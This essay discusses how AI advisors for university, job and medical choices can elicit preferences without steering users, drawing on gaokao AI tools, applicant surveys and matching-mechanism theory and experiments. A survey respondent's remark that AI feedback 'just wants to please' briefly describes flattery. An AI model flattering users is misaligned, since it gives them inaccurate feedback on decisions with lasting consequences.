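# How AI Advisors Should Elicit Preferences for Schools, Jobs and Treatments Without Steering

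## What an AI advisor needs to know, and how its picture can be wrong

An AI advisor is an AI system that asks a person about their wants and situation and recommends an option, such as a university programme, a job or a medical treatment. Most of today's advisors run on large language models (LLMs), the models trained on text that power chatbots like ChatGPT. To make a useful recommendation, an advisor needs to know about the options, which it can mostly look up, and about the person, which it has to learn by asking or guess. Using questions and tasks to learn how a person values the options is called preference elicitation. Economists who design school admissions and doctors who share decisions with patients studied this problem well before chatbots existed.

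An advisor can form a wrong picture of what a person wants without anyone lying. The person may misreport their preferences by stating or submitting something else, or the advisor's questions and lists may shape the answer.

*How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) describes how Zhang Qi, a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou, used AI to help his son apply to university. In the summer of 2026 his son had his results from the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, and had to choose from thousands of programmes at hundreds of universities. Many middle-class families hire a consultant for this, but Zhang Qi could not afford one, so he asked several Chinese chatbots. His son grew up in Shanxi, in northern China, and dreams of studying in Shenzhen, in the south. The family had known only the universities near home, and the chatbots showed them which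 universities across the country his score could get him into. Zhang Qi found the chatbots hugely helpful, though worse than a human consultant.

The big Chinese platforms' tools ask for a score, a provincial ranking, a combination of exam subjects and some personal preferences, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). The Chinese technology writer 版君 (2026) reports in *1290万考生，命运交给AI的第一个夏天* ("12.9 million candidates, the first summer of entrusting their fate to AI") that Alibaba's tool produces a report of 15 to 40 pages, with dozens of possible application plans sorted into ambitious, realistic and safe. Alibaba's Qwen assistant also identifies a candidate's interests, favourite cities, career leanings and Myers-Briggs personality type, so two candidates with the same province, score and subjects get quite different plans. Human consultants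 charge between 12,999 and 18,999 yuan for similar one-to-one service, while the AI version is free.

Mistakes are much easier to catch in some inputs than in others. A family can catch a mistyped score by checking the results slip, but they have no such record to check if the tool wrongly infers that the boy would be happy in a quiet inland city.

### How many people ask

The largest usage figure comes from iiMedia Research, a Chinese market-research firm. Zhang (2026) reported in *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao*, for the *Global Times*, that the firm expected more than 92 million people to use AI application tools in China in 2026. Xinhua gives 12.9 million as the number registered for the exam, so even if every candidate and both parents used a tool, the total would be under 39 million. The rest might be other relatives, younger pupils looking ahead, or people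 counted once for each app they used, as Zhang Qi would be. iiMedia's other estimate is easier to believe. It found that 78.4% of candidates, or about 10 million people, had used AI to search for universities or draw up a plan. More than 60% of parents treated the AI's recommendations as a key reference.

Elsewhere the numbers are lower but still large. UCAS, the charity that runs undergraduate admissions in the UK, surveyed over 4,000 applicants, future applicants and first-year students in November 2025. Its report, *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026), found that 48% of respondents who use AI had used it to explore their options, which is a little over 40% of the whole sample. In the United States, EAB, a company that sells enrolment services to colleges, reported in *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026) that 46% of more than 5,000 high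 school students were using AI in their college search in autumn 2025, up from 26% that spring. A later EAB survey (2026) found that 57% of parents had used AI to evaluate and compare colleges for their children. INTO's *The ChatGPT Generation* found a much lower share, with only 17% of newly enrolled international students having used AI in their first search for a university.

Only 10% of the AI users in the UCAS survey trusted AI with important decisions. Richards's *Three ways prospective students are using AI when applying to higher education* notes that 13% in the same survey trusted AI more than a teacher. UCAS takes this as a sign that human guidance still governs the final choice, which may well be right. But by then the shortlist exists, and a teacher who helps a student decide between five universities will probably never hear about a sixth that a chatbot talked the student out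 of earlier. EAB found that 18% of the students it surveyed had already dropped a college because of information in AI-generated search results. When UCAS asked students what would make them drop a university, only 8% named a negative response from AI. The surveys cover different countries and ask different questions, so the gap proves little, though people often underestimate what influences them.

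OpenAI announced a College Planner for ChatGPT in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* (October 2026). The planner is for US students in grades 10 to 12 who are heading for a four-year college. It starts from the student's existing list of colleges and gathers each college's requirements, deadlines and financial-aid steps into one plan. OpenAI promises that students will still work out for themselves which colleges to apply to. The planner had not gone live by 10 October, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT College Planner* (2026), a guide for college marketing teams.

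That boundary is sensible, but it has gaps. Digital Matters pointed out that the list can come from an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI has not explained how a college gets onto the list or whether the planner will ever suggest one. Even a planner that only tracks deadlines could lead a student to drop a college, if it shows fourteen unfinished tasks for that college and three for another.

The student surveys offer only indirect evidence about work and health. Careers and pathways came fourth among the higher-education topics that UCAS respondents had explored with AI, behind courses, recommendations and entry requirements. Of the AI users, 51% turned to it for advice or help with a problem, and 12% for emotional support. In the EAB student survey, 43% said AI would influence the career they pursue, but this probably reflects worry about automation as much as advice from a chatbot.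 None of these figures counts people who asked which job to take or which treatment to accept. One boy of 16 or 17 told UCAS he would not trust AI with decisions about his physical or mental health.

### From what a person wants to what they get

Information is passed on several times before a school, employer or doctor makes a decision. The person tells the advisor about their wishes, and the advisor adds its own inferences and makes a recommendation. Someone then fills in an application form, writes to an employer or talks to a doctor, and the institution uses what it receives to decide on an offer, a rejection or a treatment.

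It helps to distinguish a person's want, statement and submission. The *want* is what the person would choose if they understood the options. The *statement* is what they tell the advisor. The *submission* is what reaches the university, employer or clinic. In school admissions, the submission is often a rank-order list, the ordered list of schools that an applicant sends to a central assignment system.

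A person's first message may not say what they actually want. One student told UCAS about asking ChatGPT for universities that teach marine biology "because I wanted to be by the coast". The student may have wanted both the subject and the coast. But if the coast mattered most, the request left out every seaside university without a marine biology course, and an advisor that took it literally would have left out those universities too. The exchange was still useful, since the student got a comparison table with options they had not considered, but one follow-up question about why marine biology appealed might have made the table quite different.

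The person consulting an AI advisor is sometimes not the one who will live with the result. Zhang Qi consulted the chatbots on behalf of his son, and the parents in EAB's survey were in the same position. A father may care most about the odds of admission when his son cares most about the city.

The application form is often the reason that what applicants submit differs from what they say they want. Chinese applicants can often agree to reassignment, which means that a university may admit them to a different major if the one they chose is full. In a 2026 survey by iiMedia Research, 53.4% of candidates put the institution first and accepted reassignment. Suppose a girl tells an advisor that she wants to study architecture at a strong university. To protect her chance of admission, the advisor recommends ticking the box that accepts reassignment, and she does. Her application now says something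 closer to "any subject, at this university". Ticking the box may be the right choice, since without it she could lose the place altogether. But it trades subject against institution, and only she knows how she feels about that trade. Other applicants deliberately submit a list that differs from their true order because they think an honest one would lose them a place. Whether they are right depends on the assignment mechanism, the rule that turns lists and priorities into places.

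The last gap, between submission and outcome, can occur even when the list accurately reflects what the applicant wants, because places are scarce and other people apply too. If a popular tool recommends a programme to thousands of users because it looked underrated in last year's data, that programme stops being a safe choice. CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) reported that Chinese education experts had warned of this kind of surge in similar applications.

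The same chain occurs in medicine. Suppose a woman with a worn-out knee asks a chatbot whether to have it replaced. What she misses most is kneeling in her garden. She truthfully types that the pain is bad, and the chatbot correctly replies that replacement usually relieves pain. At the clinic she says she has decided on the operation, and the surgeon takes this as a firm preference and books it. No one has asked her about kneeling, which many people still find uncomfortable after a knee replacement.

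Each gap needs a different fix. Better questions would have helped the gardener and the student who liked the coast, while the future architect needed someone to explain a form. It is also hard for an outsider to tell which gap is present. An admissions office keeps the submission and a chatbot company may keep the statement, but nobody records what the person wanted, so researchers have to infer it.

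### What counts as steering

The problems described so far are mostly failures to understand what a person wants. An advisor can also *steer* a person, which means moving them towards an option by means other than relevant, balanced information or their own values, whether or not anyone intends it.

Many kinds of influence fall outside that definition. Suppose Zhang Qi's son can't decide between a programme in Shenzhen and one in Xi'an. An advisor that gives him the fees, course content and last year's lowest admitted ranking for both is informing him, even if he changes his mind on the spot, because the information is meant to affect his choice.

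The advisor may also have an opinion. It could argue for Xi'an on the grounds that he said he cares about robotics and low living costs, and add that Shenzhen has more technology companies nearby and is the city he has dreamed of. This is persuasion with balanced reasons. He can see the argument and the points against it, and he can reject it.

Correcting a factual error looks more one-sided. If he wrongly believes that the Shenzhen programme does not accept his combination of exam subjects, the advisor should tell him that it does. That may push him hard towards Shenzhen, but the advisor does not need to balance it with a point in favour of Xi'an, because a false belief about entry rules is not one of his values.

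The advisor would be steering him if it listed Xi'an first every time, asked three questions about rent and none about the work he hopes to do, or called one choice "sensible" and the other "bold". Even if everything it said were accurate, something other than the merits would have influenced him.

Because the definition of steering leaves out intent, a factual error can count as steering. Richards quotes a girl of 16 or 17 who got the wrong grade requirements for a course from an AI tool and found the mistake by checking the university's website. If she had believed the tool and dropped the course, this would count as steering, even though no one wanted her to drop it. That stretches the everyday meaning of the word, but it has practical advantages. A student who loses a good option to a made-up grade requirement is as badly off as one who loses it to a paid placement, and a tester can measure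 where users end up far more easily than the aims of a company or a model.

The words "relevant" and "balanced" are harder to apply, because what is relevant depends on what the person cares about. A balanced account of knee surgery has to mention kneeling if the patient is the gardener, but kneeling hardly matters to a neighbour who only wants to sleep through the night. Misunderstanding someone is a separate fault from steering them, but it easily leads to steering, because an advisor with a wrong picture of the person will pick the wrong facts in good faith and tilt the choice without saying anything false.

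### How these choices differ from shopping

One father Zhang interviewed, an IT worker, thought AI was completely fine for planning a trip but not reliable enough for university applications.

A shop's recommendation system can learn a good deal about a customer's taste without asking anything, because it can see what they bought, returned and bought again. But most people choose a first degree only once, and a patient deciding about a major operation has often never faced the decision before and may never face it again. With no past choices to study, the advisor has to rely on what the person says, so the quality of the questions matters much more.

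Mistakes are also harder to undo. Shoes can be returned, but leaving a bad job can take months, changing degree may set a student back a year, and some operations are permanent. Because these choices vary so widely in how hard they are to reverse, an advisor might reasonably ask more questions before recommending surgery than before recommending a job with a trial period.

The results of a choice also take years to appear. A student who starts a four-year course in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030, and even then will not know how the other programme would have turned out. The company behind the advisor learns little in the meantime. It can immediately measure whether the user liked the conversation, but that is a poor indicator of whether the degree will turn out well. One UCAS respondent, comparing AI's feedback on personal statements with a teacher's, complained that "AI just wants to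 please".

Finally, many people do not yet know what they want. iiMedia found that 50.7% of the parents and candidates it surveyed had only just begun to prepare their university choices. An 18-year-old who has never lived away from home may have no real view on big cities until somebody asks, and the wording of the question can then help create that view. Psychologists call such a view a constructed preference. One girl of 16 or 17 told UCAS she had asked AI, "Based on everything you know about me, where should I apply for university?" Half of the AI users in that survey use it for schoolwork, so a chatbot may have a fair amount of information about her chemistry homework but none about whether she would mind being five hours from home.

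## Working out whether an honest ranking serves the user best

Once an advisor has an accurate ranking of the schools a student wants, whether submitting that ranking unchanged serves the student depends on the assignment mechanism. The advisor therefore has to identify the mechanism before it gives any advice about the list. Two common mechanisms use the same application form but can call for opposite advice.

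### Three students and two mechanisms

Ana, Ben and Cem are applying to three schools, North, East and West, each with one seat. Ana and Ben both rank North first, East second and West third. Cem ranks East first, then North, then West. Each school also has a priority order for students, which in a real city might depend on who lives within walking distance or has a sibling at the school. North's order is Ben, Ana, Cem, and East's is Ana, Cem, Ben. West's order makes no difference here.

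Immediate acceptance is also called the Boston mechanism, after the city that used it until 2005. Every admission is final in the round in which it happens. With three honest lists, it runs like this:

1. Ana and Ben apply to North, and Cem applies to East. North admits Ben and rejects Ana. East admits Cem.
2. Ana applies to East. She has a higher priority there than Cem, but the seat has gone.
3. Ana applies to West and gets in.

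Ana would have done better to list East first. East would then have compared her with Cem in round 1 and admitted her.

Under deferred acceptance, schools hold applicants provisionally and can still drop them for someone with higher priority. The same three honest lists now give a different result:

1. Ana and Ben apply to North, and Cem applies to East. North holds Ben and rejects Ana. East holds Cem.
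2. Ana applies to East, which holds her and drops Cem.
3. Cem applies to North, which prefers Ben and rejects him.
4. Cem applies to West. Nobody is left to apply, so every school admits the student it is holding.

Ana gets East without ranking strategically. Featherstone and Niederle (2016), in *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*, attribute the difference to timing. Under immediate acceptance, a student can lock in a school ahead of someone with higher priority by listing it earlier than they do, as Cem did to Ana.

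Now suppose Ben ranks West first. No one else ranks North first, so Ana gets it under either mechanism if she ranks honestly. If she cautiously lists East first, she gets East instead of North, the school she wanted most.

| Mechanism | Ben's first choice | Ana's place if she lists North first (honest) | Ana's place if she lists East first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance | North | West | East |
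| Immediate acceptance | West | North | East |
| Deferred acceptance | North | East | East |
| Deferred acceptance | West | North | East |

Under deferred acceptance, the honest list does at least as well in both cases. Under immediate acceptance, Ana's best list depends on Ben's. Suppose North is worth 100 to her, East 70 and West nothing, and Ben lists North first with probability *p*. The honest list is then worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average, while listing East first gives her 70 for certain, because she has top priority there. The honest list is better on average only if *p* is below 30%. The advisor therefore needs to predict what Ben will do and know how much Ana prefers North to East, which a plain ranking doesn't show.

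### Why honesty is safe under deferred acceptance

A mechanism is strategy-proof if no applicant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The table shows this for Ana in two cases, but the general claim needs a proof.

Gale and Shapley introduced deferred acceptance in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962). They wanted assignments to be *stable*, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got. The result of honest rankings under immediate acceptance is not stable, because Ana prefers East to West and East gives her priority over Cem. Gale and Shapley proved that deferred acceptance always produces a stable assignment. They also proved that every applicant does at least as well in that assignment as in any other stable one, because a school rejects only students who could not have a place there in any stable assignment.

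That does not yet show that lying is pointless, because a false list changes which assignments count as stable. Dubins and Freedman (1981) supplied the missing proof in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*. They imagine equal numbers of students and universities, one seat per university, and a single lying student called Machiavelli. The order in which students apply does not affect the result, so Machiavelli can wait until every other student has a provisional place. One university then still has no applicant, and the procedure ends as soon as someone applies there.

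Suppose that honesty would get Machiavelli his fourth choice. His top three must then have rejected him before the procedure ended. He could not have got one of them by applying to the three in another order or by leaving some out. Dubins and Freedman show that a shorter set of applications never causes a rejection or a new application that the full set would not also cause. So if his lie led someone to apply to the empty university, applying honestly to all three would have done so too, and the procedure would have ended before his third choice rejected him. His third choice did reject him, so the lie can't have worked. A further step in the proof shows that adding universities he likes less doesn't help him either.

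Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, independently proved the same result and also showed that no procedure that always gives a stable assignment can make honesty the best policy for both sides. Such a procedure can do so for one side, which in deferred acceptance is the side that applies.

The advisor also has to check who makes the offers. Suppose Dina prefers City hospital and Emil prefers Coast hospital, but City prefers Emil and Coast prefers Dina. If the hospitals make the offers, City makes one to Emil and Coast makes one to Dina. Each doctor has only one offer, so both end up with their second choice. If Dina lists only City, she turns down Coast, which then makes an offer to Emil. He prefers Coast, so he drops City, and City makes an offer to Dina. She gets her first choice by pretending that Coast is unacceptable.

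The programme that matches graduates of American medical schools to their first hospital jobs once used this hospital-proposing version. Li (2024) recounts in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* that its organisers wrongly told applicants that honest ranking was best for them. Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auction. Li thinks both were genuine mistakes. An advisor that repeats an official assurance without checking the rules would pass on such a mistake.

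Dubins and Freedman's theorem covers a student who lies alone. If several students coordinate their lists, they cannot all get better places, but one may gain while the others lose nothing. In an example Gale suggested to them, one student's true first choice is a university that would eventually reject her, and she ranks it second, below the university that will admit her either way. She then no longer sets off the chain of rejections that kept her partner out of a better university. Two friends would struggle to find such an arrangement, but an AI advisor with thousands of users in one city might find many. It would then be asking some users to submit a false list for someone else's benefit, which it should not do without their informed agreement, even when it expects no harm to them.

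### Why the guarantee is hard to see

Ana could reasonably doubt this, because listing a very popular school first feels like a waste of her first choice, and under immediate acceptance it may be one. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains exactly why some honest strategies are easier to trust than others.

Li's main example compares two auctions. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person who values an object at $10 should bid $10. Bidding $11 can look better because it might win the object at $8, while bidding $10 might win nothing. The bidder has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids to see that if $11 wins at $8, so does $10. In an ascending auction, the same bidder only has to stay in while the price is below $10. Quitting early wins nothing, and staying in until $10 can't turn out worse.

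A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, from the point where it first departs from any alternative, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if honesty is obviously dominant for everyone. Li tested three pairs of mechanisms in the laboratory. In theory, both mechanisms in each pair should produce the same results, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. People played the best strategy significantly more often under that one, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

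Deferred acceptance with submitted lists fails the test, as Cem's case shows. His honest list can leave him at West, as it did above, while a list with North first could get him North if neither Ana nor Ben applies there. Lying therefore looks sensible if he compares its best result with the worst result of honesty. He has to reason case by case to see that whenever the false list would get him North, the honest one would get him North or East.

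A better procedure, such as asking students one question at a time, cannot fix this in general. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, proved that no mechanism that guarantees a stable matching is obviously strategy-proof, however the organisers arrange the questions, unless the schools' priorities are closely aligned. If every school ranks applicants by the same exam score, for example, students can choose in turn from the remaining seats, highest score first, and anyone can see that they should take their favourite. Thomas (2020), in *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof*, worked out the full set of exceptions. Either the schools disagree only about the order within separate pairs of neighbouring applicants, or, among the applicants they disagree about more widely, all but two schools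 share the same order. Priorities based on siblings and walking distance will rarely meet these conditions.

Most users will therefore have to take the guarantee partly on trust, and some misreport their preferences even when an honest ranking would serve them best, so the advisor needs to both get the rule right and explain it.

### What breaks the guarantee

The theorem assumes that students can list every school they would accept and that listing one more has no downside. Many real systems cap the list. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cem's city uses deferred acceptance but lets each student list only two schools. Cem honestly lists his top two, East and North. East drops him for Ana, North rejects him and keeps Ben, and he ends up with no school while West has an empty seat. If he had listed East and West, he would have got into West.

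A cap therefore gives Cem a reason to leave out a school he likes, but not to change the order of the schools he keeps. Once he has picked his two, he can treat the others as closed, and the usual proof applies to those two. Under capped deferred acceptance, an advisor can recommend using the odds of admission to choose which schools to list, then ranking them in true order. Choosing the schools still takes judgement. An applicant with two places on her list and twenty acceptable schools may want one ambitious choice and one near-certainty, but she decides how much risk to take.

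Application fees and essays have a similar effect even when students can list as many schools as they like. Adding a school is worthwhile only if the chance that it changes the outcome, multiplied by how much better that outcome would be, outweighs the fee and effort of applying. If the fee is $60 and the chance is 1 in 50, the school would have to be worth over $3,000 more to the applicant than what she would otherwise get. A poorer student might leave it off because she can't afford the $60, and an advisor that treats her list as a record of her preferences would wrongly conclude that she didn't like the school.

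China's university admissions fall between immediate acceptance and deferred acceptance. *Chinese College Admissions and School Choice Reforms* (Chen and Kesten, 2016) describes a family of rules that differ in how many choices the system treats as "parallel". Within a group of parallel choices, admissions stay provisional, as in deferred acceptance. They become final before the system moves on to the next group. If each group has only one choice, the rule is immediate acceptance, which Chinese provinces used under the name "sequential" mechanism. If the first group is large enough to hold everyone's whole list, the rule is deferred acceptance.

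Two parallel choices are enough for Ana. After North rejects her, she applies to East while Cem's place there is still provisional, and she gets the place. But in a province with hundreds of universities, a student who fills every parallel choice with ambitious ones can still find, on reaching the next group, that the good safe ones are full. Sorting choices into ambitious, realistic and safe, as Alibaba's tool does, is therefore a reasonable response to the rules. The sorting should affect which universities go into the group, but within the group, as in a capped list, it gives no reason to rank a safe university above an ambitious one that the student prefers.

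Chen and Kesten found that every province that abandoned the sequential mechanism moved to one that was harder to manipulate. Their laboratory comparison, *Chinese college admissions and school choice reforms* (2019), found the same order, with participants ranking honestly most often under deferred acceptance, less often under the parallel mechanism and least often under immediate acceptance. An advisor still needs to know how many parallel choices the user's province allows in the year they apply, since advice that suits a student with many could hurt a student with few.

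### Jobs and treatments

The American medical match now comes close to the ideal case. Applicants do the proposing, but the organisers have adjusted the procedure so that couples can look for jobs together, which slightly weakens the guarantee that an honest ranking is best. Li's 2024 article cites computer experiments in which the probability that an applicant could gain by misreporting was about 1 in 10,000. Nobody could identify such a chance in advance, so an advisor should tell a medical student to rank the programmes in true order. The guarantee doesn't cover how many programmes to apply to or how to behave at interviews.

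Most people look for work without a central system to collect their rankings. Offers arrive at different times, and employers themselves ask applicants what they want. Gale and Shapley opened their paper with a similar problem in college admissions, where an applicant who tells a college that it is her third choice may feel, "perhaps not without reason", that she is hurting her chances.

Employers have a reason to ask candidates how they rank their options. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, discuss a small model in which two schools with one seat each have the same two applicants and time for only one round of offers. If both schools make an offer to the stronger applicant, one seat stays empty and the weaker applicant gets nothing. Each school would therefore like to know who will accept, and so would two firms with one vacancy each. A candidate who convinces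 each firm that it is her first choice may get an offer she would otherwise have missed.

No theorem guarantees that honesty is the user's best strategy here, so the advisor should keep what she tells it separate from what she tells the employer. The advisor needs to know that she would prefer the other firm so it can help her decide whether to let an offer expire. The employer has no right to that ranking, and she can explain truthfully what attracts her to the job without revealing it. The advisor should not write "you are my first choice" for her if that is untrue. The employer would take the statement as fact and might rely on it, whereas everyone in a central assignment knows that the submitted list is an input to the assignment rules.

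Patients usually don't compete with each other for treatment, except for organ transplants or where waiting lists are long. The gardener with the worn-out knee doesn't lose an operation because a neighbour wants one too, and her surgeon needs accurate answers to advise her well. When patients do have a reason to misstate their answers, it more often comes from eligibility rules. Suppose her insurer pays for a knee replacement only if the patient reports pain of at least 7 out of 10, and hers is usually 5. Saying 7 would get her the operation, but it would also give a false figure to the surgeon who has to judge whether the operation is worth the risk.

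An advisor can help her without inventing anything by telling her the rule, asking whether 5 describes her worst days or her average ones, and pointing out any appeal or exception that covers loss of function. If she still falls short, the advisor should tell her. A false pain score misstates a fact, as does a false address on a school form, and neither is comparable to moving East above North.

### Should the advisor help people strategise?

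Immediate acceptance and its variants are still in use. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) lists college admissions in China and public schools in Charlotte, Beijing and Barcelona among the places that use or have used them. England banned rules of this type in 2007. Where they remain, an advisor that always recommends an honest ranking will sometimes cause Ana to be assigned to West.

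The main argument for helping her is fairness. In 2003, a Boston parents' group was already trading strategies, such as putting a liked but undersubscribed school first, or following a popular first choice with a less popular "safe" second. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) modelled a city in which some families strategise perfectly and others rank sincerely. The sincere families' children in effect lose their priority to the sophisticated families' children. The sophisticated families do at least as well in the best equilibrium of the Boston mechanism as they would under deferred acceptance, so they have little reason to welcome reform. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues found that many unassigned Boston students could have got a school on their list with a different strategy, which helped persuade the city to change the mechanism. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant,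 said that a strategy-proof mechanism "levels the playing field" for parents who don't strategise well.

A free advisor might do some of that levelling where the mechanism stays in place. It would help parents like Zhang Qi, the Guangzhou driver who couldn't pay for a consultant. Ana's gain does leave Cem worse off, since he drops from East to West. But she had priority over him at East all along, and he would have got the seat only because she answered honestly.

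Sincere families do not always lose under the Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance, however. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) studied large markets in which many applicants share the same priority, and found that some sincere students prefer the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance, while others do worse under it. The Boston mechanism can also put seats to better use when lotteries decide between applicants, because only those who badly want a popular school will risk their first choice on it.

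People are also bad at strategising. In one part of Featherstone and Niederle's experiment, three "Top" and two "Average" students competed for two seats at a Gold school worth 100 points, one at Silver worth 67 and one at Bronze worth 25. Everyone had the same preferences, the schools favoured Top students, and lotteries broke ties. Suppose both Average students list Silver first and Bronze second, and two of the Top students list Gold first and Bronze second. If the third Top student does the same as the other two, she has a two-thirds chance of Gold and otherwise gets Bronze, for an average of 75 points. If she instead ranks honestly, with Silver second, her average falls to about 67, because Bronze fills up while she is applying to Silver, which is already full. The advantage of skipping Silver is hard to spot. Even with feedback and repetition, participants' rankings were generally far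 from the best responses to what others did.

In another part of the experiment, students' preferences differed in a way that made honest ranking the best response when others ranked honestly under immediate acceptance. Participants ranked honestly about as often as they did under deferred acceptance, and got better results. So an advisor that learns a mechanism can be manipulated still has to work out whether this user, facing these rivals, would gain from ranking dishonestly.

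Basteck and Mantovani (2021), in *Aiding Applicants*, tested a modest form of help: telling applicants after each round how many of them had put each school first. In Berlin, 192 people took a reasoning test and then applied repeatedly to four schools with four seats each, under immediate acceptance. Half of them received this information. Under one set of preferences, the share of best replies was 34% with the information and 19% without it. Under a second set, it was 30% and 21%. The average loss from strategic mistakes was 37% and 48% lower with the information, respectively.

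The information did not help everyone equally. Without it, people in the top half of the reasoning test were 4.3 times as likely as the rest to find the best reply under the first set of preferences and 2.3 times as likely under the second. With it, those figures fell to 1.7 and 1.2, but the gap in earnings between the two halves did not shrink significantly. Under the first set, the information also led to more misreports that did worse than honesty would have. Some people who are told that a school is popular realise that they should change their list, but change it in the wrong way. The bottom fifth also fell further behind the top fifth under the first set.

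This is a reason not to hand users a table of last year's numbers and leave them to work out a list themselves. It is less informative about an advisor that works out the list and explains it, which Basteck and Mantovani did not test. Such an advisor could spare people the calculation that many of them got wrong. But it would have a different problem if it became popular, as their second set of preferences shows. In that equilibrium, three of four students with identical preferences list school A first, and the fourth lists school B. If one advisor told all four to list B, eight applicants would compete for B's four seats, while A, which all four preferred, would have exactly as many applicants as seats. The advisor would have to give different advice to students with the same preferences, or at least predict the effect of its own recommendations.

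On balance, the advisor should help the user work out whether an honest ranking serves her best, because keeping quiet would leave the advantage with families who have a consultant or a well-informed parents' group. But it should recommend departing from her true order only when it knows the rules and has decent evidence about demand, and it should tell her what she could lose if the forecast is wrong. If the evidence is weak, Ana may be better off taking a chance on the school she loves than giving it up because of a guess about Ben.

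### Keeping the true ranking and the submitted list apart

This is easier if the advisor keeps two lists. The advisor starts with the true ranking and asks the user to ignore her chances of admission, with a question such as "If every one of these schools offered you a place tomorrow, which would you take?" If the odds come up at this stage, she may rank North lower because she expects a rejection, and no one can tell later whether she disliked it.

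The advisor then looks up the current official rules for her city and year to find out who proposes, when admissions become final, how many schools she may list, what each application costs and whether the schools can see her ranking. Under applicant-proposing deferred acceptance with no cap and no fees, she submits her true ranking. If there is a cap, the advisor selects which schools to list and keeps them in her true order. Under immediate acceptance, it may also suggest a different order. If it can't establish which rules apply, it should say so and tell her to ask the admissions office before she reorders any schools.

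When the user's true ranking differs from the proposed submission, the advisor should show both side by side with a reason for every change. Ana's record would list her true order as North, East, West and her proposed submission as East, North, West. A note would explain that Ben has priority at North and will probably list it first, that Ana is certain to get East if she puts it first, and that doing so means missing a place at North if Ben goes elsewhere. She can then accept or reject the change.

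The advisor keeps Ana's true ranking on record after she submits her list. Suppose she prefers North but listed East first, and East admits her. If a family then moves away in August and frees a seat at North, an advisor that had saved only the submitted list would treat East as her first choice and not tell her about the seat.

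## Recognising when people misreport what they want

Under a strategy-proof mechanism, nobody gains by submitting a false preference list, yet many people submit one. It is hard to know how many, because a list alone does not show whether it matches what the person wants. A student who ranks a local college above a famous university may prefer the college, or she may have given up on getting into the university.

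The simplest way to detect misreporting is to ask people afterwards. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, describe a survey of 579 American medical students in which 17% said that the list they had submitted to the national match was not their true order. Such surveys probably miss many cases. When Hassidim and colleagues compared Israeli applicants' answers with the lists they had submitted, fewer applicants admitted misreporting than had done it.

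Researchers therefore look for lists that no plausible preference could explain, or run experiments in which they decide what each school is worth to each participant, usually by assigning it a sum of money.

### Applicants who passed up free funding

Since 2014, Israeli graduate programmes in psychology have admitted students through a version of deferred acceptance. Some programmes offer the same place with and without funding, and applicants rank the two as separate options. The organisers told applicants in many ways that honest ranking was best, that their lists would stay private and that the funding had no conditions. Hassidim and colleagues examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 in which a preference for the unfunded place could show up. They found that 137 of them (19.5%) ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out, although it is hard to imagine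 anyone preferring the place without the money.

That figure is a minimum for those lists, because nobody can tell from a list that an applicant who ranked Tel Aviv above Haifa in fact preferred Haifa.

Hungary offers a similar test on a much larger scale. About 100,000 people a year apply for bachelor's degrees there, also through a version of deferred acceptance, and they too rank funded and unfunded places separately. According to *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2017), the application fee depends on the number of programmes, so a student who has listed the unfunded version of a biology degree can add the funded version at no extra charge. The published article, *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023), reports that 11% of applicants gave up a free chance of a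 tuition waiver.

Some of these choices may not have been mistakes. From 2012, students who took state funding had to agree to work in Hungary for some years after graduating or repay the money with interest. Someone who planned to move to Vienna might have preferred to pay. Shorrer and Sóvágó answer that she could still have applied for the funded place, declined the funding once she got in and kept her place. That is a good answer if applicants knew they could decline the funding and keep the place.

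Artemov, Che and He found the same kind of choice in Australian university admissions, so the pattern is not peculiar to one country's rules.

### Experiments in which the researcher sets the payoffs

Applicants in the American medical match should be likely to report their preferences honestly, because they are highly educated, the result shapes their careers, and they get months of training and advice about the system. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, recruited 1,714 of these applicants from 25 medical schools in 2017, just after they had submitted their real lists and before they knew the results.

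Each student applied to five imaginary hospital programmes, competing with 49 simulated students for ten places at each. A place at the top programme paid a $50 gift card, and the others paid $25, $15, $10 and $7.50. The researchers told the students that the algorithm used in the real match would assign the places, and gave each student a random test score that affected how the programmes ranked them. Their best strategy was to list the programmes from the most money to the least, but 23.3% did not. Nearly two thirds of these students listed all five in the wrong order, and most of the rest left programmes out.

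Students who said they had misreported their preferences in the real match were more likely than other students to misreport in the experiment (33.0% versus 22.6%). This suggests that the misreporting measured in the experiment also happens outside it.

Parents usually fill in the forms for school choice, but experimenters had hardly studied them. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, recruited 324 parents around Colchester in England, and 216 students for comparison. Groups of 18 competed for 18 seats at seven schools. Participants earned £55 for a seat at their favourite school and £2 for one at their least favourite. They could see how many seats each school had, how many people had priority over them there, and how many others would earn most from it. They then ranked the schools once, as a parent would.

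Of the 108 parents who used deferred acceptance, 26% submitted their true preference order. Among students, 26% did so when offered the same payments as the parents, and 18% when offered half as much. Yet 88% of the parents had passed a quiz on how the mechanism worked.

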